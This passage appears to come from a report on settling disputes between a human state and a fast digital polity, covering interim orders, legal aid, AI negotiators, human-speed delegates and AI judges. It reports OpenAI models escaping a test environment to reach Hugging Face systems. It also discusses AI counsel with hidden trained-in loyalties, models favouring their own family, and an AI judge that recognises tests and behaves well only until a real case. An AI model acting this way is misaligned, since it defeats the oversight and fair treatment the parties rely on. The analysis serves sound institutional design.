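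All these guarantees fail if the honest side runs out of money during the contest, since the refund comes at the end. If there are several honest parties, they can pool their deposits. *BATTLE for Bitcoin* (2025) describes a procedure that suits a poor party better. The party fights a few opponents first, then uses its winnings to pay the deposits for a round against about twice as many. Starting with one opponent, it could get through 1,000 in ten rounds without putting up more of its own money than the first deposit. A human state could negotiate for something similar, with the costs it is awarded in its first cases paying for the later ones.

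The blockchain system in *Accord* (2026) uses paid jurors for questions that nobody can check step by step, such as whether a freelancer did acceptable work. In its example, a dispute over 2,000 digital dollars costs the filer 15 and takes about four days, including 72 hours in which either side can appeal. But an attacker can bribe jurors or buy a majority of the stakes that entitle people to serve, so the system is safe only for disputes worth less than the cheaper attack would cost. By that rule, the digital polity's $100 million claim would need a jury that cost more than $100 million to corrupt.

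### When the facts change before the ruling

In March 1999 Germany asked the International Court of Justice to stop the United States from executing Walter LaGrand, a German citizen in Arizona. The Court ordered a stay about a day later, without holding a hearing, but Arizona executed him the same day. More than two years later, the Court ruled that its interim measures are binding and that the United States had breached this one.

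One day is extremely fast for an international court, but it is 2.7 years for the digital polity. If the polity had asked for an order when the power went off and the forum had taken a day to issue it, more than half of the 40-hour cut would have been over.

A judge deciding in a hurry also has to guess who is right. In *American Hospital Supply v. Hospital Products* (1986), the American judge Richard Posner suggested granting a temporary order if

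P × H₁ > (1 − P) × H₂,

where P is the chance that the claimant will win in the end, H₁ is the irreparable harm to the claimant if the judge wrongly refuses the order, and H₂ is the irreparable harm to the other side if the judge wrongly grants it. Suppose a continuing power cut would do the polity $45 million of irreparable harm, while an order to restore supply would cost the state $5 million that it could never recover. The judge should then order the supply restored if the polity's claim has more than a 10% chance. This seems sensible, but it makes the estimate of harm more important than the merits, and the polity knows far more than anyone else about what a power cut does to its members.

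Automatic rules can take effect sooner than any judge can act. American stock exchanges normally halt trading for 15 minutes when the S&P 500 share index falls 7% in a day, which gives people time to think. BoLD also automatically blocks withdrawals that depend on a disputed result. This makes a two-week wait for a ruling tolerable, although everyone else's withdrawals are delayed too. The treaty could likewise require the state to keep supplying a minimum amount of power until the forum rules. If the polity lost, the state would be paid from a deposit.

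In *Law at the Speed of AI*, Blycha, Myint and colleagues (2026) go further and propose applying the law before each action, arguing that courts rule slowly and after the fact. They would register every AI agent, link it to a legally responsible person, and have software check its actions against machine-readable contracts and laws as it works. The proposal still needs testing in practice, and it can't bind unregistered agents.

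A dispute of this general kind may already have happened. During an internal security test in 2026, OpenAI's models escaped from the test environment and reached the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. JAMS's *AI-on-AI Incidents* argues that only a handful of engineers on each side fully understand the technical decisions behind such an incident. It recommends joint sessions with neutral experts, so that both companies can agree on the facts sooner than they would in a lawsuit. JAMS sells mediation, so it has an interest in recommending it, but it accepts that mediation can't replace a public investigation. For two polities, agreeing on the facts would at least shorten the time a temporary rule had to hold.

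Automatic rules have the same gaps as any other precise treaty rule, and they also tend to become permanent. If the minimum supply continues until the forum decides, and the decision takes four years, the polity gets 4,000 years of electricity by its own count and has no reason to hurry. The treaty could counter this by requiring whichever side benefits from the temporary rule to add to its deposit every week, so that both sides want a decision.

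## Can lawyers and delegates put the two sides on an equal footing?

Besides setting deadlines and page limits for filings, a forum could change who argues the case. It could give the weaker side, the human state, a better advocate, which would have to be an AI system. It could also require the digital polity to appear only through human-speed delegates, who must think and speak at human pace during the proceedings. Courts have long experience with the first approach but almost none with the second.

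### People who cannot argue for themselves

A seven-year-old injured by a car can sue the driver, but an adult has to run the case. In England this adult is called a litigation friend, and in the United States a next friend or a guardian ad litem (a guardian for one lawsuit). Adults who lack the mental capacity to conduct a case are represented in the same way. Under the English rules, the litigation friend must act fairly and competently and have no interest that conflicts with those of the person they represent. A judge must approve any settlement, because that person can't tell whether it is a good one.

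A representative appointed for someone who lacks legal capacity decides what to argue, as well as speaking for that person. In *R.P. and Others v. the United Kingdom* (2012), a local authority wanted to place a baby for adoption against the wishes of her mother, who had a learning disability. The Official Solicitor, who acts for people without capacity, thought the mother had no arguable case and did not oppose the plan. The European Court of Human Rights found no breach of her right to a fair hearing, but insisted that people in her position need a way to challenge the Official Solicitor's appointment.

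A human government doesn't need a guardian, because it knows what it wants from the electricity case even if it can't follow the logs. Under England's Mental Capacity Act, capacity is judged separately for each decision, and nobody can be treated as incapable until all practicable help has failed. By that standard, the state should get help with the evidence but still decide for itself whether to settle.

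Guardians might suit some of the digital claimants better. Minds that stopped when the power failed could not instruct a lawyer, and a few may never have restarted. Hanson's 2016 book *The Age of Em* imagines a society of software copies of human brains, which he calls ems. Its chapter on law, *Rules*, points out that a court could ask an archived em what it wanted and consult the close copies of an erased one. A close copy would know the erased em's wishes far better than an adult knows a baby's, but it might also want a share of the damages.

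Most people who struggle in court are capable of instructing a lawyer but can't afford one. The usual remedy is legal aid. The leading European case on how unequal the parties' legal help may be, Steel and Morris v United Kingdom, arose from a leaflet criticising McDonald's.

### Two campaigners against McDonald's

In 1986 London Greenpeace, a small campaign group unconnected with Greenpeace International, produced a leaflet called "What's wrong with McDonald's?" It accused the company of destroying rainforest, selling unhealthy food, mistreating animals and exploiting children through advertising, among other things. McDonald's could not sue the group because it was not incorporated, so the company hired seven private investigators to find out who was behind the leaflet. They went to more than forty of the group's meetings.

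In 1990 McDonald's sued five people for libel over a leaflet, and three apologised. Helen Steel, who earned about £65 a week in a bar when she had work, and David Morris, an unemployed former postal worker bringing up a young son alone, refused. English law required them to prove that the leaflet was true. They applied for legal aid, but the scheme did not cover libel. The European Court of Human Rights' judgment in *Steel and Morris v UK* (2005) describes the resources each side had.

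| | Steel and Morris | McDonald's |
|---|---|---|
| Money | about £40,000 in donations | an estimated £10 million or more |
| Lawyers at the trial | volunteers, on three occasions | senior and junior barristers who knew libel law, and solicitors |
| Witnesses who gave oral evidence | 59 | 71 |
| Transcripts from July 1995 | £25 a day, three weeks late | about £750 a day, without the delay |

The trial lasted 313 court days, from June 1994 to December 1996, and was the longest in English history. The two defendants made mistakes that a lawyer would probably have avoided. Morris had signed a statement in an unrelated housing case that referred to "leaflets we had produced", and McDonald's used it as an admission. He said it should have read "allegedly produced", and his solicitor wrote a letter explaining the error, but the defendants didn't realise until the evidence had closed that the letter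 was inadmissible. They also dropped six of their seven grounds in an interim appeal the day before the hearing, wrongly believing they could raise them later.

The judge took six months to write a 762-page judgment. He found it true that McDonald's exploited children in its advertising and was responsible for cruelty to some animals, but untrue that it had destroyed rainforest or knowingly exposed customers to a serious risk of food poisoning. After an appeal, Steel owed £36,000 and Morris £40,000. By 2005, McDonald's had not tried to collect the money.

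Steel and Morris then took the United Kingdom to the European Court of Human Rights. The government replied that the English judges had gone out of their way to help the defendants. The trial judge had reworded their questions to witnesses, and the Court of Appeal had done its own legal research to supplement their arguments. The European Court agreed that a state need not pay for total equality between litigants. Whether a litigant needs legal aid depends on the stakes, the complexity of the case and their ability to conduct it. Three years earlier, the Court had found no breach when an experienced journalist, John McVicar, defended a libel claim without legal aid, in a trial that lasted just over two weeks and concerned one main allegation.

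This case was much larger, with 40,000 pages of documents and experts on diet, disease and food safety. The Court ruled unanimously that occasional volunteers and patient judges were no substitute for "competent and sustained representation by an experienced lawyer". It found breaches of the rights to a fair hearing and free expression, and awarded Steel €20,000 and Morris €15,000 for what they had been through.

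The state in the electricity case would therefore need more than sympathetic judges, because its dispute is at least as complex. But the Court was comparing some legal help with very little, whereas the state would need counsel as good as its opponent's. The ruling also went against the United Kingdom, which ran both the courts and the legal aid scheme. No government has that role over two polities, so their treaty would have to say who must provide counsel for the weaker side.

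### How much a better AI negotiator gains

Researchers have let AI systems of different ability bargain with each other to test how much the quality of the state's AI counsel would matter.

In Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026), AI agents bargained over real belongings on behalf of 69 of the company's employees. In December 2025, each employee told an AI interviewer what they wanted to buy and sell, and their agent then worked with no further human involvement. Anthropic ran the market four times in parallel. In two runs, every agent was Claude Opus 4.5, Anthropic's most capable model at the time. In the other two, each person had an even chance of getting a much smaller model, Claude Haiku 4.5.

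People represented by Opus closed about two more deals on average than those represented by Haiku. For the same item, an Opus seller got $2.68 more than a Haiku seller, and an Opus buyer paid $2.45 less than a Haiku buyer, each about an eighth of the average price. One broken folding bicycle went to the same buyer for $65 when Opus was selling and $38 when Haiku was.

People with the weaker agent did not notice their disadvantage. On a scale where 4 means fair to both sides, participants rated Opus's deals 4.05 and Haiku's 4.06. Of the 28 people who had each model once in the mixed runs, 17 preferred Opus's deals and 11 preferred Haiku's, a split that chance could easily produce. They could see their own deals but could not know what a better agent would have achieved, and a state with mediocre counsel would have the same difficulty. These were friendly trades among colleagues, though, and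 people might examine a $100 million settlement more closely.

In *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026), pairs of models bargained as buyer and seller in a supply chain and then swapped roles.

| Pair of models | First model's profit when it sells to the second | Second model's profit when it sells to the first |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 and GPT-5-mini | $931 | $680 |
| Gemini-3-Pro and Qwen3-Max | $587 | $315 |
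| GPT-5.2 and Qwen3-Max | $616 | $467 |
| Gemini-3-Pro and GPT-5.2 | $843 | $711 |

The top row best isolates the effect of ability, because both models come from OpenAI and one is a smaller version of the other. The paper links the other gaps to bargaining habits that differ between developers, since some models favour the buyer even when selling. In *The Illusion of Rationality* (2025), one model proposed how to divide 100 units of money, and the other could accept or bargain. As proposer, Gemini 2.5 Pro kept about 83 units on average against the smaller GPT-4.1 mini.

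Bargaining skill doesn't depend only on general ability. *LLM Rationalis?* (2025) had models haggle over a house for which the buyer hoped to pay $225,000 and could pay at most $235,000. GPT-4.1-nano, one of OpenAI's smallest models, often captured the entire gain as seller. GPT-4o-mini did badly even when the scenario gave it the stronger position, and kept settling near $225,000 whatever the balance of power. The state should therefore test how well its counsel bargains, rather than choose a model on exam results alone.

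It may also matter whether a party is buying or selling. *The Automated but Risky Game* (2025) found that the seller's model affected the outcome much more than the buyer's. Against a GPT-3.5 seller, the price reductions won by the best and worst buyers differed by only 2.6%. In a settlement, the digital polity is in effect selling its claim and the state is buying it, so on this evidence better counsel might gain the state little. But in Anthropic's market the effects were about equal for buyers and sellers, and those agents were newer.

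It is also unclear how much a client can help its counsel by giving it better instructions. Telling an agent to bargain aggressively made no significant difference in Anthropic's market. *Advancing AI Negotiations* (2025) describes a competition of about 120,000 negotiations in which warmth, dominance and planning all affected the results. The contestants wrote and repeatedly refined their agents' instructions, whereas Anthropic's staff were interviewed for less than ten minutes. A government might therefore do better by repeatedly refining its instructions than by issuing them once.

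### Whose lawyer is it?

In *Governing AI Agents*, Kolt (2025) draws on the law and economics of agency, which deal with people who act on behalf of others. An agent usually knows more than the client, needs some discretion and may be disloyal. The traditional remedies are to reward good work, monitor the agent and punish breaches. Kolt argues that these remedies may fail with AI agents that nobody can interpret and that work at superhuman speed.

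Even instructing such an agent is hard. Kolt considers a user who tells an agent to turn $100,000 into $1 million on a retail website within a few months. The instruction leaves open which methods are allowed, when the agent must ask permission and whether it may delegate. "Win the electricity case" is just as vague. The state's counsel might admit that the grid was badly run to sound candid about the forecasts, or might offer thirty years of cheap power in return for dropping the claim. A government would want to know about either plan beforehand.

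Speed makes this worse. If the state's AI counsel thinks as fast as the polity's lawyers, the two sides' lawyers could fit about eleven months of bargaining into eight hours overnight. The minister would wake to a finished draft and a record too long to read. Counsel fast enough to keep up with the polity's lawyers would therefore be much faster than the state it represents. The state could insist that counsel stop for approval at agreed points, but then the case would move at human speed again.

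The state could check its AI counsel by testing it on old disputes whose answers the state knows, having human lawyers examine a random sample of its steps, or getting a second AI's opinion. If each adviser misses a serious flaw 30% of the time and their mistakes are unrelated, both miss it 9% of the time, but if the second adviser is a copy of the first, the figure stays near 30%.

By the same arithmetic, it matters whether the state's counsel shares a developer or a lineage with its opponent. A human law firm normally can't represent both sides of a dispute, mainly because its loyalties would be divided and secrets might leak. Two copies of one AI system could keep every secret and still share blind spots, so the state's copy might miss the same flaw that the polity's lawyers missed. The polity could also rehearse against its own copy of the state's counsel. And a developer, or an earlier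 generation of the polity, could have trained a hidden loyalty into both sides' lawyers.

There is some evidence that language models are biased towards their own kind. *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations* (Panickssery, Bowman and Feng, 2024) found that models rating summaries tended to score their own higher, even where human raters saw no difference in quality. This is far from deliberately losing a case, but AI counsel that finds a related model's arguments unusually convincing could harm its client without being disloyal. The negotiation experiments provide little evidence on this. Anthropic's agents were all versions of Claude, and nothing in the market was designed to reveal whether they favoured one another.

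The only AI capable enough to represent the state may come from the same developer as the digital polity. Suppose this AI would give the state a 50% chance of winning if loyal and 10% if disloyal, while a weaker system that is certain to be loyal would give it 35%. The more capable AI is then the better choice if its chance of being disloyal is below 37.5%. That margin looks generous for one case, but a good record in small disputes would be only modest evidence of loyalty in a large one.

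### Slowing the digital polity's speaker

In the MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy's *Q&A with Robin Hanson*, Hanson puts the typical em at 1,000 times human speed, the same ratio as in the electricity case. His Overcoming Bias post *Fast Em Bosses* argues that ems who often talk to humans would run at close to human speed. When two ems of different speeds meet, the slower one could move to faster hardware for the conversation. A human can't, so the digital polity's representative would have to slow down.

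Almost any digital mind could serve as a delegate. The polity could slow down one of its lawyers, or make a slow copy and keep the original at home. Hanson expects ems to retire to slower speeds after a career of perhaps a century by their own clocks, which would provide plenty of experienced candidates. But he also expects faster ems to be richer and have higher status, so the polity's leaders might not feel bound by a slow retiree's promises.

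The forum would have to verify the delegate's speed, and nobody can do that by listening. A fast mind can think for a subjective week during a natural ten-minute pause. Hanson argues that each party gains more from a faster mind in more important negotiations, so the temptation to cheat would be greatest in the biggest cases.

The forum would therefore have to control the delegate's hardware. It could run the delegate on a sealed computer in the hearing room, with a limited processor, no network connection and a meter on the power supply. If power use is proportional to speed, a mind secretly running 1,000 times faster on similar hardware would use about 1,000 times the power. The check would be less reliable if the polity had found a more efficient way to think. The polity would also need assurance that the computer couldn't copy the delegate or read its mind, so both sides would have to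 inspect the machine.

The delegate's authority matters as much as its speed. If a delegate has to refer every offer home, the fast minds there do the negotiating. The polity could authorise it to settle within a range, say up to $60 million, and promise to approve or reject anything outside that range within an hour, which is about six weeks of its own time. Limited authority can also be a bargaining advantage because, as the economist Thomas Schelling pointed out in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), a negotiator who can't concede more is hard to push. The forum could reduce this advantage by having both sides deposit their delegates' instructions with a neutral official before the talks.

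### What a slow delegate already knows

The main weakness of human-speed delegates is that they slow down only the hearing. The polity can still spend centuries of its own time preparing, and its delegate can memorise the results before the hearing.

Suppose every answer the delegate gives could lead to five plausible follow-up questions. Over six questions, that makes 15,625 possible lines of questioning. A single fast lawyer who spent an hour of its own time on each could prepare them all in less than 16 calendar hours. The delegate would then need a good memory but hardly any thinking time. Chess players similarly memorise opening moves found by a computer and then play them without its help. The advantage ends when the opponent plays something unexpected, so judges could make the preparation less useful by asking their own questions and calling for new evidence.

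Breaks would let the polity prepare again for anything it had not expected. A 15-minute break gives the delegate's colleagues about ten days, and a 17-hour overnight break gives them almost two years. The US Supreme Court has ruled on breaks of both lengths in criminal trials. In *Geders v. United States* (1976), it held that a trial judge violated a defendant's right to counsel by forbidding him to speak to his lawyer during a 17-hour break in his testimony. In *Perry v. Leeke* (1989), it allowed a similar ban during a 15-minute break. A digital polity could fairly argue that cutting off its delegate for a whole hearing went well beyond both bans.

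Isolation would also leave the delegate out of date. During a sealed two-week hearing, 38 years would pass at home. The polity might have new leaders who wanted to settle, or have found the missing log that proved its case, while its delegate kept arguing from the old instructions.

The fairest compromise may be to isolate a whole team, so that the delegate can consult colleagues who are also running slowly. Extra advice could come from what Hanson calls spurs, copies that work for a few hours and then end or retire. *Rules* suggests using isolated spurs to keep legal advice private. If ending a copy seems too much like killing it, the forum could require the polity to retire it instead. The forum might also let the team receive urgent news from home, provided that the state received the same message and the forum adjourned if the news changed the case. But even a one-page message could contain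 the best idea from two years of work at home.

Limiting how fast a delegate can think or speak does not help if the delegate is simply cleverer. In 2024, researchers at Google DeepMind reported a chess program that chose its moves without searching ahead. It reached a rating of 2895 against humans in fast games on Lichess, about grandmaster level. It had learned to judge positions beforehand, so it could play well without looking ahead during the game. Similarly, a delegate forced to speak slowly can still point out a flaw that no human would have seen.

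The forum could go further and require the polity to speak through human lawyers, who would be no cleverer than the state's. But those lawyers could read out a script they didn't understand, and a polity with an honest but difficult case might be unable to explain it to them.

### The four advantages

Neither remedy deals with all four advantages that the digital polity has in the electricity case.

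| Advantage | AI counsel for the state | Human-speed delegates for the polity |
|---|---|---|
| Arguing better | Removes most of it, if the counsel is equally able and loyal | Removes quick replies, but not preparation or superior intelligence |
| Waiting longer | Shortens the state's preparation, but not the cost of waiting | No effect |
| Predicting the judges | Offsets it, if the state can test its drafts on an equally good model | Limits changes of tactics during the hearing, but not earlier testing |
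| Controlling the evidence | Helps the state read what the polity hands over, but not find what it withholds | No effect |

The first and third rows suggest using both remedies. Fast counsel could do the state's preparation, where a slow delegate makes no difference. The delegate rule would protect the humans at the hearing, who have to follow the argument and decide whether to settle. The state would depend heavily on its counsel before the hearing but much less during it.

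The digital polity's control of the evidence needs a different remedy. In *Rules*, Hanson describes a police spur that examines private data in isolation and, if it finds no violation, reveals only that fact before it ends. A similar inspector could search all of the polity's logs for evidence that it knew its forecasts were false, and report only whether such evidence existed. But each side would have to be sure that the other had not tampered with the inspector. Bostrom and Shulman raise the same problem about AI systems built to enforce treaties.

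## Could an AI be the judge?

An AI judge could both search the logs and decide the case, whereas an inspector would leave the decision to someone else. It might read a billion log entries, follow an argument that no human judge could, and rule within the hour, which would spare both sides a long wait. It could make the decision alone or only draft it for a human to approve, and the best-known system in use today only drafts.

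### A draft for a human to sign

In late 2025 the American Arbitration Association opened its AI Arbitrator to two-party construction disputes that an arbitrator can decide on documents alone. Both parties must agree to use it. According to National Law Review's *The AI Arbitrator Is Here* (2026) and Mondaq's *Would You Let AI Arbitrate Your Dispute?*, a case goes through six steps:

1. The claimant pays $2,500 and files a claim, and the other party has ten business days to respond.
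2. The parties take turns to upload their arguments, evidence and legal authorities, with ten days for each turn.
3. The AI summarises the claims and evidence, and the parties point out any mistakes.
4. A human arbitrator, whom either party may reject, reads the summary and the parties' comments and confirms the structure of the legal analysis.
5. The AI drafts an award with reasons, which can include damages and legal costs.
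6. The human arbitrator approves, edits or rewrites the draft and issues the award.

The association trained the system on more than 1,500 earlier construction awards, and arbitrators and construction lawyers helped refine it. The awards show how arbitrators usually reason, including their bad habits. Omer Er, a New York lawyer, warned in Mealey's International Arbitration Report that such a system could entrench old biases and suppress legal arguments that were not in its training data. Most arguments about digital minds would be missing from that data.

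The association estimates from early testing that the system would save 35% to 45% in cost and 20% to 25% in time compared with ordinary documents-only construction cases. Quinn Emanuel's *The AI Arbitrator* (2026) reports that the system had not issued an award by March 2026, so the estimates presumably come from trial runs.

In *AAA-ICDR® to Launch AI-Native Arbitrator, Transforming Dispute Resolution*, the American Arbitration Association promised to extend its AI arbitrator to more industries and higher-value claims during 2026. In mid-May, according to the National Law Review, the arbitrator still took only construction claims of up to $25,000, and disputes between health insurers and providers were to be added next. The digital polity's $100 million claim would be 4,000 times that limit. The Resolution Simulator already covers other commercial disputes, but it is for rehearsing a case.

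It is unclear how carefully the human arbitrator must check the draft, and the association has published no firm guidance, according to Mondaq. Two American lawyers, Lisa Richman and Jessica Sabbath, told Mealey's International Arbitration Report that an arbitrator who relies on the draft without studying the evidence is more likely to miss an error, while one who studies all the evidence may save little time or money. In the electricity case, a human couldn't study all the evidence, so an arbitrator who signed the draft would largely be trusting it.

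People who work with AI every day may also check it less. The American Arbitration Association's *Trust in Legal AI Grows with Experience* (2026) found that arbitration professionals who regularly use AI trust it significantly more than those who don't. The title implies that use creates trust, but people who already trust AI are also more likely to use it. Either way, reviewers who use AI regularly might be less suspicious of it.

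### An award that cited cases nobody could find

On 22 April 2026 the Quebec Superior Court set aside an arbitrator's award because it concluded that he had handed his job to an AI. The case, *Association des ressources intermédiaires d'hébergement du Québec (ARIHQ) v. Santé Québec* (2026), began when a care home claimed about C$1.2 million for 23 months in which it had places available but received no payment. Its agreement gave it 90 days to raise a dispute, but the association representing it sent the notice almost three years after the health authority's refusal. In August 2025 the arbitrator dismissed the claim as late.

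The arbitrator's award relied on one article, three court decisions and one arbitration award. Nobody could find the article, and the decisions didn't exist. The reference numbers given for the court decisions led to unrelated cases. The health authority objected that there was no expert evidence of AI use. The judge, Martin Sheehan, thought the fictitious sources were enough to show, on the balance of probabilities, that the arbitrator had delegated his authority and failed to check the result.

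The arbitrator may well have reached the right result. Sheehan had no power to correct mistakes of law, and he rejected the argument that the short deadline violated public policy, because Quebec's Court of Appeal had already upheld a 120-day notice rule in a building contract. He set the award aside because the parties had chosen a particular person to decide and were entitled to that person's own reasoning. He also cited the Court of Appeal's observation that judges often discover their first impression was wrong only when they try to write reasons for it. He ordered the parties to choose a new arbitrator within 60 days.

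The ruling doesn't forbid arbitrators to use AI. Sheehan said that a case involving minor use of AI, or errors on a less important point, might end differently. Mayer Brown's *Canadian Court Annuls Arbitral Award for Delegation to AI* (2026) calls the annulment the first of its kind to be publicly reported. An American challenge, *LaPaglia v. Valve*, raised a similar complaint, but the court dismissed it on jurisdictional grounds without deciding the question, according to Mondaq's *From Algorithms to Awards*.

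Simson (2026), in *AI Use In Arbitration Faces Red-Line Questions*, asks how anyone could detect excessive reliance on AI without a glaring sign such as invented cases. The Quebec parties had evidence of it only because the tool cited decisions that didn't exist. A better tool would have cited real ones, and the arbitrator could have delegated just as much without anyone noticing. A forum therefore can't rely on spotting misuse afterwards, and needs a record of what the AI contributed and what the human did with it.

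### Do AI judges follow the law too closely?

In *Judge AI*, Posner and Saran (2025) gave OpenAI's GPT-4o a simulated appeal in an international war-crimes case that 31 US federal judges had decided in an earlier experiment. The case had four versions, which varied whether the defendant was sympathetic and whether the lower court's decision followed precedent. Precedent strongly affected GPT-4o's decisions, but sympathy for the defendant didn't. The federal judges responded to sympathy, and precedent had no detectable effect on their decisions. Changing GPT-4o's instructions did not make it behave more like the judges.

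Their follow-up, *Silicon Formalism* (2026), used a case in which a driver gives a friend a lift and injures him in an accident. The judge had to decide which American state's law applied. The researchers varied whether the governing law was a firm rule or a flexible standard, how sympathetic the parties were, and where the accident happened. According to Lawtee Blog's *Has the AI Inflection Point Arrived for the Legal Industry?*, GPT-5 gave the legally correct answer every time. The 61 federal judges who had decided the same case were right about half the time.

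The gap is striking, but the judges had less than an hour, and GPT-5 might have seen the published experiment in training. Also, under a flexible standard, "correct" means the answer the researchers thought best. Each experiment used variations of a single case, so neither shows how the models would do across a court's whole workload.

The University of Chicago Law School's *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones?*, a report on a lecture by Posner, calls strict rule-following "formalist" and openness to fairness or sympathy "realist". A formalist judge would have advantages in the electricity case. Human judges might feel sympathy for families in cold houses but none for paused software, and a judge unmoved by sympathy would at least not disfavor the digital polity for that reason. The loser could also check more easily whether the judge had applied the treaty's words.

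However, a formalist judge can be easy to exploit. If the polity holds the grid's frequency at 49.6 hertz to get round a treaty threshold of 49.5, a judge who follows only the words will rule for the polity, while one who also considers the clause's purpose might rule for the state. Formalism would therefore probably favour the stronger side over time, even if the judge had no preference between the parties.

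A model that gives consistent results in a legal experiment may still be inconsistent when it interprets a text. In a 2024 insurance case about whether installing an in-ground trampoline counted as landscaping, the American judge Kevin Newsom asked chatbots the question and suggested that they might help courts find the ordinary meaning of words. But Jonathan Choi, in *Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models Are Unreliable Judges* (2025), found that models' answers to such questions depended heavily on how he phrased the question, how he processed the output and which model he used. If rewording a question can change the answer, a party that can test thousands of wordings has an advantage.

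These studies are about interpreting law or words when the facts are given, but the hardest question in the electricity case is whether the polity knew that its forecasts were false. AI judges had mixed results in the debate experiments, where they had to decide which side was telling the truth.

### Judges from the same family

An AI judge may have something in common with one of the parties. In *Who Judges Matters*, Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026) tested whether models favour answers from their own family, meaning models from the same developer and series. They had each of four families judge every pairing of the families' answers to 194 prompts, in both orders, for a total of 9,312 judgments. No model judged its own answers.

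Awuni and colleagues compared how much support each model family's answers got from its own judge and from the other three. Checking only whether Qwen judges prefer Qwen answers would have been misleading, because those answers may just be better.

| Family that wrote the answers | Support from its own family's judge | Average support from the other judges | Difference (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
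| Gemma 2 | 54.3% | 45.9% | 8.4 |
| Qwen 2.5 | 62.0% | 54.4% | 7.6 |
| Yi 1.5 | 49.7% | 42.1% | 7.6 |
| Llama 3.1 | 54.2% | 50.9% | 3.4 (before rounding) |

All four families gained, by 6.7 points on average. Familiarity may be part of the reason. Judges assigned roughly twice as much probability to each word-like unit of text when it came from their own family, and the family effect shrank by 61% once the researchers allowed for this. They caution that this doesn't prove familiarity causes the preference.

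The order of the answers mattered even more. When the researchers swapped it, 55.4% of verdicts reversed, including 78.8% of Gemma's. Judges that guessed would reverse at most half the time, so these judges were systematically choosing by position. A forum could have the AI judge hear the case in both orders and accept a verdict only if both verdicts agree. But if more than half of verdicts reversed, the rule for undecided cases, such as dismissing the claim, would settle most disputes.

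The test used older open models and general questions, none of them legal disputes. The judges also weren't very good. When two human raters agreed on a question, the AI panel matched them 57.1% of the time, while always giving the most common answer would have matched them 42.1% of the time. Better models might be much less sensitive to order. The family preference is harder to predict, because a digital polity's advocate and a related judge could share centuries of writing and training.

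If the average lift of 6.7 points applied to an evenly balanced electricity case, a related judge would find for the polity about 57% of the time. Three related judges voting independently would give the polity a majority about 60% of the time, because voting amplifies a bias they all share. Drawing the judges from three different families would help, but Awuni and colleagues found that a panel's make-up changed 18.5% of outcomes relative to a balanced panel, so the parties would dispute its membership.

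### Strong enough to follow, weak enough to check

The only AI able to follow the digital polity's best arguments may be closely related to the polity's members and share their assumptions and blind spots. Humans might instead choose an older, weaker AI that they have studied for years and are confident they understand. But the polity's advocate could confuse such a judge or make arguments it can't follow.

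A biased judge can still be better for the humans than a neutral one that makes many mistakes. Suppose a forum hears 100 disputes, and each side is right in 50 of them. The error rates below are invented.

| AI judge | Wrong decisions | Deserved cases the humans win | All cases the humans win |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong, but leans towards the polity | 10, all against the humans | 40 of 50 | 40 |
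| Weak, neutral and hard to sway | 40, half against each side | 30 of 50 | 50 |
| Weak and swayed by the better advocate | 40, with 30 against the humans | 20 of 50 | 30 |

The humans win fewer cases overall with the strong judge than with the weak neutral one, but they win more of the cases they deserve to win. Given these numbers, a state that intends to keep its promises should probably prefer the strong judge. A weak judge is also unlikely to stay neutral, because the humans' opponent would be the better advocate in every case.

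But humans who can't follow the strong judge's reasoning can't tell whether it makes ten errors or forty. It could also decide 99 small cases perfectly and favor one side only in the case that matters.

A forum might use both a strong AI and a weaker, trusted one. The strong AI would decide the case, and the weaker AI and human reviewers would check its decision step by step, as in doubly-efficient debate. If a conclusion has no steps they can check, the forum would have to either trust the strong AI or rule against the party with the burden of proof.

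### Choosing and testing the judge

Both polities should have a say in choosing the AI judge. In human arbitration, parties often strike names from a shared list until an acceptable one is left. Two polities could do the same with AI systems, preferably before any dispute arises, since a party that knows the case can work out which candidate would favour it. They would also have to ensure that the exact version they chose is the one used, for example by each keeping a digital fingerprint of it.

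One great advantage of an AI judge over a human one is that the parties can first test it on thousands of cases. They would need more than 400 evenly balanced cases for an 80% chance of detecting a leaning of 6.7 percentage points, and almost 20,000 for a leaning of one point. A human judge couldn't hear that many cases, but an AI might finish them in a day.

Decided cases from human courts are a natural place to start testing an AI judge, but the AI may have read them in training, and the courts may have decided them wrongly. Nigeria's lost arbitration against P&ID would be a good test, with the names and details disguised. It could show whether a candidate that saw only the arbitration record would question Quinn's statement or ask the experts what Nigeria's lawyers forgot to ask. The parties could also stage disputes in a simulated power grid, where they would know for certain whether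 the forecasts were honest.

Some tests should present the same dispute twice with the human and digital parties swapped. A fair judge would reach the same result on the same conduct. The published results should report errors against the human party separately from errors against the digital party.

Someone also has to run the tests. Stanford Law School's *Legal AI's Legibility Problem* describes a proposal for independent, neutral public bodies to evaluate legal AI, and mentions the US National Institute of Standards and Technology. Such an agency would suit American lawyers choosing software, but in a dispute with a digital polity it would belong to one of the parties, so a joint body would have to run the tests.

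A judge that passed the tests could still be unsafe, because it might recognise them and behave perfectly only until a real case. Open testing also makes the judge easier to manipulate, since a party with its own copy can try out drafts on it. Antoine Smiley and Eugenie Rogers, lawyers at Reed Smith, told Mealey's International Arbitration Report that parties may do something similar to the AI Arbitrator with "shadow" models that imitate it. It would be safer to let both sides run a limited number of tests on a sealed machine that neither controls, and to draw the judge for each case from several approved systems.

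A right of appeal to humans would be a further safeguard. It works best on questions that humans can judge, such as whether a cold winter counts as an emergency. If a finding drew on a billion log entries, human appeal judges could check only the parts they understood and would tend to approve the rest. They could at least examine a random sample of findings in depth. The digital polity might object to any appeal heard only by humans, since members of the other polity would always have the final word.

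### Does authority need a human?

The American law professor Eugene Volokh argues that we should evaluate an AI judge by the opinions it writes. In *Chief Justice Robots* (2019), he proposes a contest in which a program competes against, say, ten people of average skill at the same task, and a panel of people evaluates the results. If the program's opinions are at least as persuasive as the average human's, he would accept it as a judge, however it produced them.

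Choosing a judge by how persuasive its opinions are has some appeal for two polities, because it treats human and digital candidates alike. But persuasiveness is a poor test of a mind much cleverer than its evaluators. AI systems already out-persuade champion debaters in conversation, and a very capable one might write an equally convincing opinion for either party. Evaluators could make the contest stricter by asking each candidate to write an opinion for each side of the same case. If they find both convincing and can't tell which is right, their approval is little evidence that the candidate decides cases correctly.

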